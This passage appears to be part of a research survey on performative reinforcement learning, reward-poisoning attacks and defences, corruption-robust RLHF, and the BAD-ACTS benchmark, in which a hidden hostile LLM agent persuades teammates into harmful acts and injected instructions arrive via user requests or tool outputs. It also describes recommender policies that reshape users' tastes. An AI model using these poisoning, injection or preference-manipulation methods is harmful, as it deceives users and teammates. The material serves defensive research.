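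All three methods converge under suitable conditions. The two delayed methods can converge with less regularisation when the environment depends strongly on its past but only weakly on the current policy. The mixed method also needs less data per round. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, it needs only about 37% as many samples from the last round as the ordinary delayed method. The theorem holds for such a low v only if the environment changes slowly, because otherwise the older data would be misleading.

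In experiments in a similar grid world, with those settings, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 trajectories per round, the mixed method converged fastest. It did so whether the follower moved 50% or 15% of the way to its new response in each round. The advantage seems to come from the extra data in each update, which the ordinary delayed method discards.

### Large state spaces

A recommender system has far more than ten states, and the bounds in the 2023 paper grow with the number of states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by D known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The amount of data required then depends on D rather than the number of states, though it grows with the fifth power of D.

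The new analysis also improves the results for small problems. An example is a problem with ten states and four actions, a separate feature for each state-action pair, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.0002.

| | 2023 theorem | Linear theorem |
|---|---|---|
| λ must exceed | about 39,000 | about 0.02 |
| Margin for approximate stability (highest possible return: 10) | about 2 million | about 0.9 |

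The second guarantee is informative, but unlike the first, it does not apply if the transition probabilities react too strongly, however much regularisation is used. In this example the limit on their sensitivity is about 0.0036, so the guarantee does not cover the earlier case of 0.01.

Mandal and Radanović also bound how sensitive the environment can be when it consists of m followers who respond to the learner and to one another. The bound grows exponentially with m. If each follower has two actions, the bound is more than 100,000 times larger for ten followers than for one. They note that such growth is unavoidable in general, but that games with a simple structure, in which each agent interacts with only a few others, can avoid much of it. Applying the theory to a service with millions of users therefore requires either measuring the combined response directly or finding such a structure.

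### Several learners at once

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) models several agents learning at the same time in an environment that reacts to all of them. Its motivating example is AI assistants, which change their users' preferences in ways that competing assistants can exploit. The paper restricts the model to *potential games*, where a single function measures how much any agent gains or loses by changing its own policy. Agents can then improve independently without endlessly cycling through responses to one another.

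In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its policy if the environment stays fixed. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that one always exists if the environment responds smoothly. It is also close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy even when the environment reacts to the change. The gap between the two disappears as the reaction weakens.

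They then ask whether agents that each follow their own gradient will find such an equilibrium. Ordinary gradient steps are guaranteed to produce at least one approximately stable joint policy along the way, with an error that depends on how strongly the environment reacts. *Natural* gradient steps, which adjust for how action probabilities are represented, do better. Under further assumptions, they converge to an exact equilibrium in the long run.

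The experiments used a safe-distancing game and a congestion game. The agents took more rounds to settle when the environment reacted more strongly, and under the strongest reactions in the safe-distancing game they kept moving within a region of stable equilibria. Natural gradients converged faster. Adding a regulariser sped up their convergence further, but in some cases left the agents with more to gain from changing their policies.

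### Methods that seek the optimal policy

All this work aims at stability, but the one-state example shows that a stable policy can get less reward than an unstable one. Chen and Huang (2025) make this their main objection to the group's approach in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Performative prediction has a similar problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Oesterheld and colleagues on an AI whose forecasts influence what they predict. Such an AI can usually find a forecast that comes true once announced, but that forecast may still score arbitrarily badly.

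The gradient shows the difference between the two goals. In the one-state example, raising θ slightly has two effects on the average reward. The policy plays a more often and b less often, which changes the reward by −2κθ per unit of θ. The payoffs themselves shift, which adds κ(1 − 2θ). Retraining responds only to the first effect and pushes θ down to 0. The optimal policy is at θ = 0.25, where the two effects are −0.1 and +0.1 and cancel.

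To follow the full gradient, a learner has to know how the environment would react to policies that it has not yet used. Chen and Huang estimate this by comparing the returns of slightly altered policies. They prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time, for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness, if this regulariser outweighs the environment's reaction. This condition is demanding too. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, their formula requires the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to be below about 7 in 10 million, even if everything else is as favourable as possible. (They measure sensitivity against changes in the policy, not in the occupancy measure, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

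In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) extend the standard formula for the gradient of a policy's return to environments that react to the policy. They prove that the resulting algorithm converges to performatively optimal policies, with or without a bonus for randomness. In their experiments, the algorithm outperformed the existing methods designed for stability.

### When the environment is made of people

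These methods increase return, but return is not all that matters when the environment consists of people, because the term that retraining leaves out is the reward for changing them. By definition, an optimal policy will influence users whenever doing so increases return, whereas retraining takes users as they are in each round and gives the policy no credit for influencing them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a calm video always gives a reward of 0.6, while a sensational one gives 0.4 + 0.4θ, where θ is the share of sensational videos that the service shows. The reward rises with θ because users acquire a taste for what they see. If the service starts with θ = 0.3, sensational videos give a reward of 0.52, so retraining without a regulariser drops them and users keep watching calm ones. A learner that follows the full gradient also takes into account the growing taste for sensational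 videos, which more than makes up for the short-term loss. It raises θ to 1, which is the optimal policy because every video then gives a reward of 0.8, but this reward depends on giving users a taste they did not have before.

Retraining to a stable policy removes only one reason for manipulation, namely that the learner benefits from changing people. A learner without that incentive can still change people a great deal, and where it ends up may depend on where it started. In the same example, θ = 1 is also stable, and plain retraining would have ended there as well if the service had started with θ = 0.6.

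Influence can also be good. A tutoring program should change its students, and one that treated their present abilities as fixed at every step might never set exercises that are dull now but help later. The optimal policy could then be much better for people than a stable one. Which policy to seek therefore depends on the reward. If the reward measures something that remains good for people after they have changed, such as what a student can do, there is a case for seeking the optimal policy. If it measures clicks or viewing time, the stable policy seems safer, but a designer who wants to protect users' preferences would have to add that aim to the objective, since neither policy's definition includes it.

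## Learning from corrupted data and withstanding attacks

People can change a policy by tampering with what it learns from. Steering a learner is formally the same as attacking it, as in the earlier example of an AI system that nudges its human partner. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) note this equivalence in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, where they connect poisoning to *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose training material for a learner.

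### The smallest change that controls a learner

The attacker picks a target policy π† and looks for altered rewards R̂ that make it the best policy while staying as close as possible to the true rewards R:

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + δ for every other deterministic policy π.

Here ρ̂ is a policy's average reward under the altered rewards, and δ is the margin by which the target policy must beat its rivals. With 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ rival policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues show that the target only has to beat the 100 that differ from it in a single state. If every policy keeps returning to every state, the problem always has a solution, so an attacker who controls the rewards can teach any deterministic policy.

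Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 per trip (invented numbers), and an attacker wants it to prefer the second by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change, in Euclidean distance, lowers the first reward to 0.6 and raises the second to 0.7. If the robot is still learning, the attacker can do better by leaving the second reward alone and lowering the first to 0.4. This change is larger, but the attacker has to make it only when the robot takes the first route. A no-regret learner does that less and less often, so the average change per trip falls towards zero. The attacker has to know the true environment, but not the robot's learning algorithm.

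Changing the transition probabilities is harder. For instance, if every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. In a simulation with four states, attacks on transitions became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85, while attacks on rewards only required larger changes. A follow-up by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, covers attackers who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

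### Using the attacker's thrift against it

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a learner that sees only the poisoned rewards, which the attacker may have changed by any amount. The learner can still look for signs of tampering if the attacker wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker stops as soon as the target policy leads by δ, so a rival policy that trails by exactly δ is suspicious.

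Suppose the robot in the earlier example knows that δ = 0.1. From the observed rewards of 0.6 and 0.7, it infers that the true rewards are 0.6 + α and 0.7 − α, for some unknown α of at least 0. It looks for the policy with the best worst case. If it takes the first route on fewer than half of its trips, a large α makes its true reward arbitrarily low. If it takes the first route on more than half, the worst case is α = 0, where that route is inferior and each extra trip on it lowers the robot's reward. The best choice is therefore to split its trips evenly. The robot then earns 0.65, halfway between the 0.5 the attacker intended and the 0.8 it could have earned.

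With many states, the defence is a linear program over occupancy measures. It maximises the return under the poisoned rewards, with one constraint for each suspicious rival. The resulting policy's true return is at least as high as its poisoned return, which the learner can calculate. In the example, both are 0.65. Banihashem and colleagues also bound the loss relative to that of an undefended learner, but only under a condition on which states the policies visit. When the condition fails, the defence does worse than the attacker's own policy for some true rewards. In a four-state test, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34.

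The defence's weak point is its reliance on an estimate of δ. A learner that underestimates δ finds no suspicious alternatives and adopts the attacker's policy unchanged. Overestimating δ does no harm if there was an attack. But if 0.6 and 0.7 are the robot's genuine rewards, splitting its trips reduces its average reward by 0.05 per trip with no benefit, and the robot cannot tell whether its rewards were altered. An attacker who knows about the defence could also change the rewards more to create a larger margin than the learner expects. Random noise in the rewards hides the exact ties on which the method relies, and in the experiments, noise added after the attack noticeably weakened the defence.

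### When a share of the records is false

The group's later work makes no assumption about the attacker's goal but limits how much data the attacker can corrupt. The attacker can inspect the whole dataset and replace up to a fraction ε of the records with arbitrary ones. A single extreme record can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so the learner needs *robust estimators*, which limit the influence of outlying records.

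Some error always remains. If an adversary changes 1% of the rewards from 0 to 1, the average rises by 0.01, and the data then looks exactly like uncorrupted data from a slightly better environment. A larger dataset does not help, because the adversary can change 1% of that too. At best, the error is proportional to the corrupted fraction ε.

Poor coverage makes corruption more harmful, because an adversary can concentrate on the records that matter most. In the earlier trip-log example, a good policy spent 10% of its time in a situation that made up 0.1% of the data. With ε = 0.001, an adversary could rewrite every record of that situation.

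The group's three main papers on this problem use the same kind of linear model as its work on large state spaces, here with d features for each state and action (or combination of actions). The strongest coverage condition, *uniform coverage*, requires the data to vary enough in every direction of the feature space to reveal each feature's effect. The papers differ in what the records contain and how much they can weaken this condition.

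**Two-player zero-sum games.** In the setting of Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, each record holds a state, both players' actions, the reward and the next state. The learner wants a pair of policies close to a Nash equilibrium. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game:

1. A robust regression estimates the value of each combination of actions.
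2. The learner makes a low and a high version of each estimate, with a wider gap where the data are thin. (Under uniform coverage it can leave out this adjustment.)
3. It solves the game at that step under both versions. The player who wants a high reward takes its policy from the low version, and the opponent takes its policy from the high one, so each prepares for the worst.
4. The resulting values feed into the calculation for the step before.

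With one agent, data that cover a good policy can be enough, but in a game it is not enough to cover the equilibrium. Suppose the logs contain only rounds in which the first player plays *a* and the second plays *b*, and the first player's payoff is 0. If the second player could have answered *a* with an action that lowers that payoff to −1, then *a* is a poor choice, but the logs would contain no evidence of this. The data must therefore also cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium, a condition called *unilateral coverage*.

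Nika and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of Hdε, where H is the number of steps. If the data still have uniform coverage after the corruption, their method achieves an error of order H²dε, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. If unilateral coverage holds only for the clean data, the error is of order H²d^(3/2)√ε. A mild extra condition on the features makes the error linear in ε again, but with a factor of d³.

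With ten steps, ten features and a corrupted fraction ε = 0.01, the first bound is 10 and the second about 316, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.04 they are 40 and 632. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 over ten steps, so the first bound is informative only below 1% corruption, and the second only when fewer than about one record in 100,000 is false. Without uniform coverage, the learner must also be given ε in advance, because any method that succeeds on clean data without being given ε will fail badly on some corrupted dataset, however small ε is.

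**Human feedback for one agent.** In RLHF a record is a pair of trajectories and a judgement of which is better. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the adversary flip judgements, alter trajectories or do both, in up to a share ε of the pairs. They assume that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₀))), where r₁ and r₀ are the total rewards of the two. The method has three steps:

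1. Fit a reward function while leaving out the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst. With 1,000 comparisons and ε = 0.04, the algorithm drops 40, refits, drops the 40 that now fit worst, and continues until the fit stops improving.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the fitted one.
3. Choose a policy that does well compared with a reference policy even under the least favourable of these reward functions. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

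Under uniform coverage, the fitted reward function is close to the true one, so the learner can skip the second step and run an existing corruption-robust method once. The error is then nearly proportional to ε.

With weaker coverage, the learner has to search the set of plausible reward functions, and to do this it needs the slope of the best achievable return, meaning how that return changes with the reward function. Existing robust methods estimate only the return itself. Calculating the slope from small differences between these estimates magnifies their errors, and the final error grows as ε^(1/4). The number of runs grows as 1/ε³, which is a million at ε = 0.01. Mandal and colleagues therefore built a new robust method that also estimates the slope, which equals the average features the best policy encounters. Under one further coverage condition, this method improves the error to √ε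 and needs far fewer runs.

**Human feedback for several agents.** *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) combines the two problems. Each pair of trajectories comes with n judgements, one for each agent, and the adversary may again change anything in a share ε of the records. The learner uses the same trimming to fit a reward function for each agent, then makes low and high estimates of what each agent would get under a joint policy. It picks the joint policy under which the agents appear to have least to gain by deviating. The error is the sum of all n agents' possible gains from deviating, and is nearly proportional to nε under uniform coverage and to n√ε under unilateral coverage.

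In the second case, the learner again needs a slope, this time at an equilibrium it does not know, so it instead uses the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data.

Both versions have to check every joint policy, which is infeasible for all but tiny problems. A third version finds a weaker solution, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents follow a shared plan that can coordinate their actions, and no agent would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore it. This version keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Whether √ε is unavoidable under unilateral coverage is still open.

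The table shows how the error grows with ε alone, without constants or the factors for steps, features and agents.

| Data | Coverage | Error grows as | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games | Uniform | ε | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Zero-sum games | Unilateral, clean data only | √ε | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, one agent | Uniform | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| RLHF, one agent | Weaker | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
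| RLHF, one agent | Weaker, with the further condition | √ε | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, several agents | Unilateral | √ε | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The errors in the lower rows start higher but grow more slowly as corruption increases. Halving an error of order √ε requires removing three quarters of the false records, while halving one of order ε^(1/4) requires removing 94%. The "nearly linear" rate for RLHF is hardly better than √ε at these levels of corruption and becomes clearly better only when ε is much smaller.

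*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extends this approach to environments that react to the learner. An adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the data the learner retrains on. The learner estimates gradients with robust averages instead of ordinary ones, so it still converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to √ε.

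A limit on the share of false records suits cases where a few raters are malicious or careless, but it works less well when every rater is slightly biased, because then no record is entirely clean. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that keeps collecting judgements from M sources, and instead limit each source's total bias over K episodes to ω. They obtain regret of order √(K/M) + ω and prove that this dependence is essentially the best possible. With 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10, while the second stays at 50.

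### Training a transformer against attackers

These guarantees are weak at high levels of corruption, where the group has turned to experiments. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer that learns a new task from its context, a running record of its actions and rewards, while its parameters stay fixed. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in that record can mislead the model after training has ended.

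The new model, AT-DPT, adds a stage of adversarial training to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), an existing model that learns from many sample tasks to predict the best action given such a record. In each of 200 tasks, an attacker learns to falsify rewards to lower the model's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. At the same time, the model learns to predict the truly best action from the falsified record.

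In the main test, each method chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards, and the attacker could falsify each reward with probability 0.4. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. The baselines included Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems, and versions of both that other researchers designed to resist corruption.

| Regret (lower is better) | Attacker trained against this method | Random falsification | No attack |
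|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the rest against trained attackers, including those trained against other methods. Under random falsification, which it had not trained on, it had the highest average regret of the six, although the differences from DPT and UCB were within the margin of error.

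A harder test used an adaptive attacker, a transformer that adjusted its falsifications based on the record of the interaction so far. Against this attacker, the regret of an AT-DPT trained only on fixed attackers rose from 23 to 88, about as high as that of the standard algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised regret without any attack from 14 to 21. The protection therefore depends heavily on anticipating the right kind of attacker.

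In a small grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned an average of 242 under attack. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, earned 237, but only after 100 practice episodes in the same grid. In a simulated 3D room, AT-DPT earned 105 under attack and PPO, a widely used algorithm, earned 84. Without an attack, PPO earned 124 and AT-DPT earned 113. Adversarial training also requires tasks whose best actions are already known. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct answers in the five-option test with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

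### Teams of language-model agents

An attacker can corrupt an agent in a team of language-model agents instead of corrupting data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, a benchmark of five simulated teams that plan travel, act as a personal assistant, write financial articles, develop software, or debate the answer to a question. One agent in the team is secretly hostile and keeps up its normal role while trying to persuade another agent to do something harmful that the hostile agent cannot do itself.

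The core dataset has 238 such actions, and a larger set of 699 is meant for training attackers and defences. The actions include writing insecure code, deleting files, impersonating institutions, spreading misinformation, slipping in advertisements and buying things without permission. All the tools are simulated, so no real harm can result.

The researchers tested eight models and let each agent in a team play the hostile role in turn. An attack counted as successful if at least one of these attempts worked, so the success rates are higher than they would be with a single hostile agent chosen at random.

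| Model | Overall success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59% |
| Command R | 49% |
| Qwen3 | 40% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages. Attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 13% of the time in the debate but 95% of the time in travel planning. Within the Llama and GPT families, the more capable model was more vulnerable. However, the hostile agent always ran on the same model as the other agents, so a higher rate may mean that the model is better at manipulating, not that it is easier to manipulate. The newest models tested in the current version of the paper, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from spring 2025, so the rates may not hold for the agents in use at the end of 2026.

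Nöther and colleagues also tried two weaker attacks on six of the models. Malicious instructions inserted into the user's request succeeded in 36% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, and instructions hidden in a tool's output succeeded in 14% to 59%.

As a defence, they added a *guardian agent* that reads the messages between agents and stops the whole run if it detects a hostile one. On the four models tested, this cut the attacks' success rate by between 27% (GPT-4.1) and 63% (Mistral Nemo). Applied to the overall rates above, these cuts would still leave about 55% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 22% of those on Mistral Nemo succeeding. The guardian did not noticeably affect normal work. In runs without a hostile agent, a language model grading the teams' plans gave them an average of 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it.
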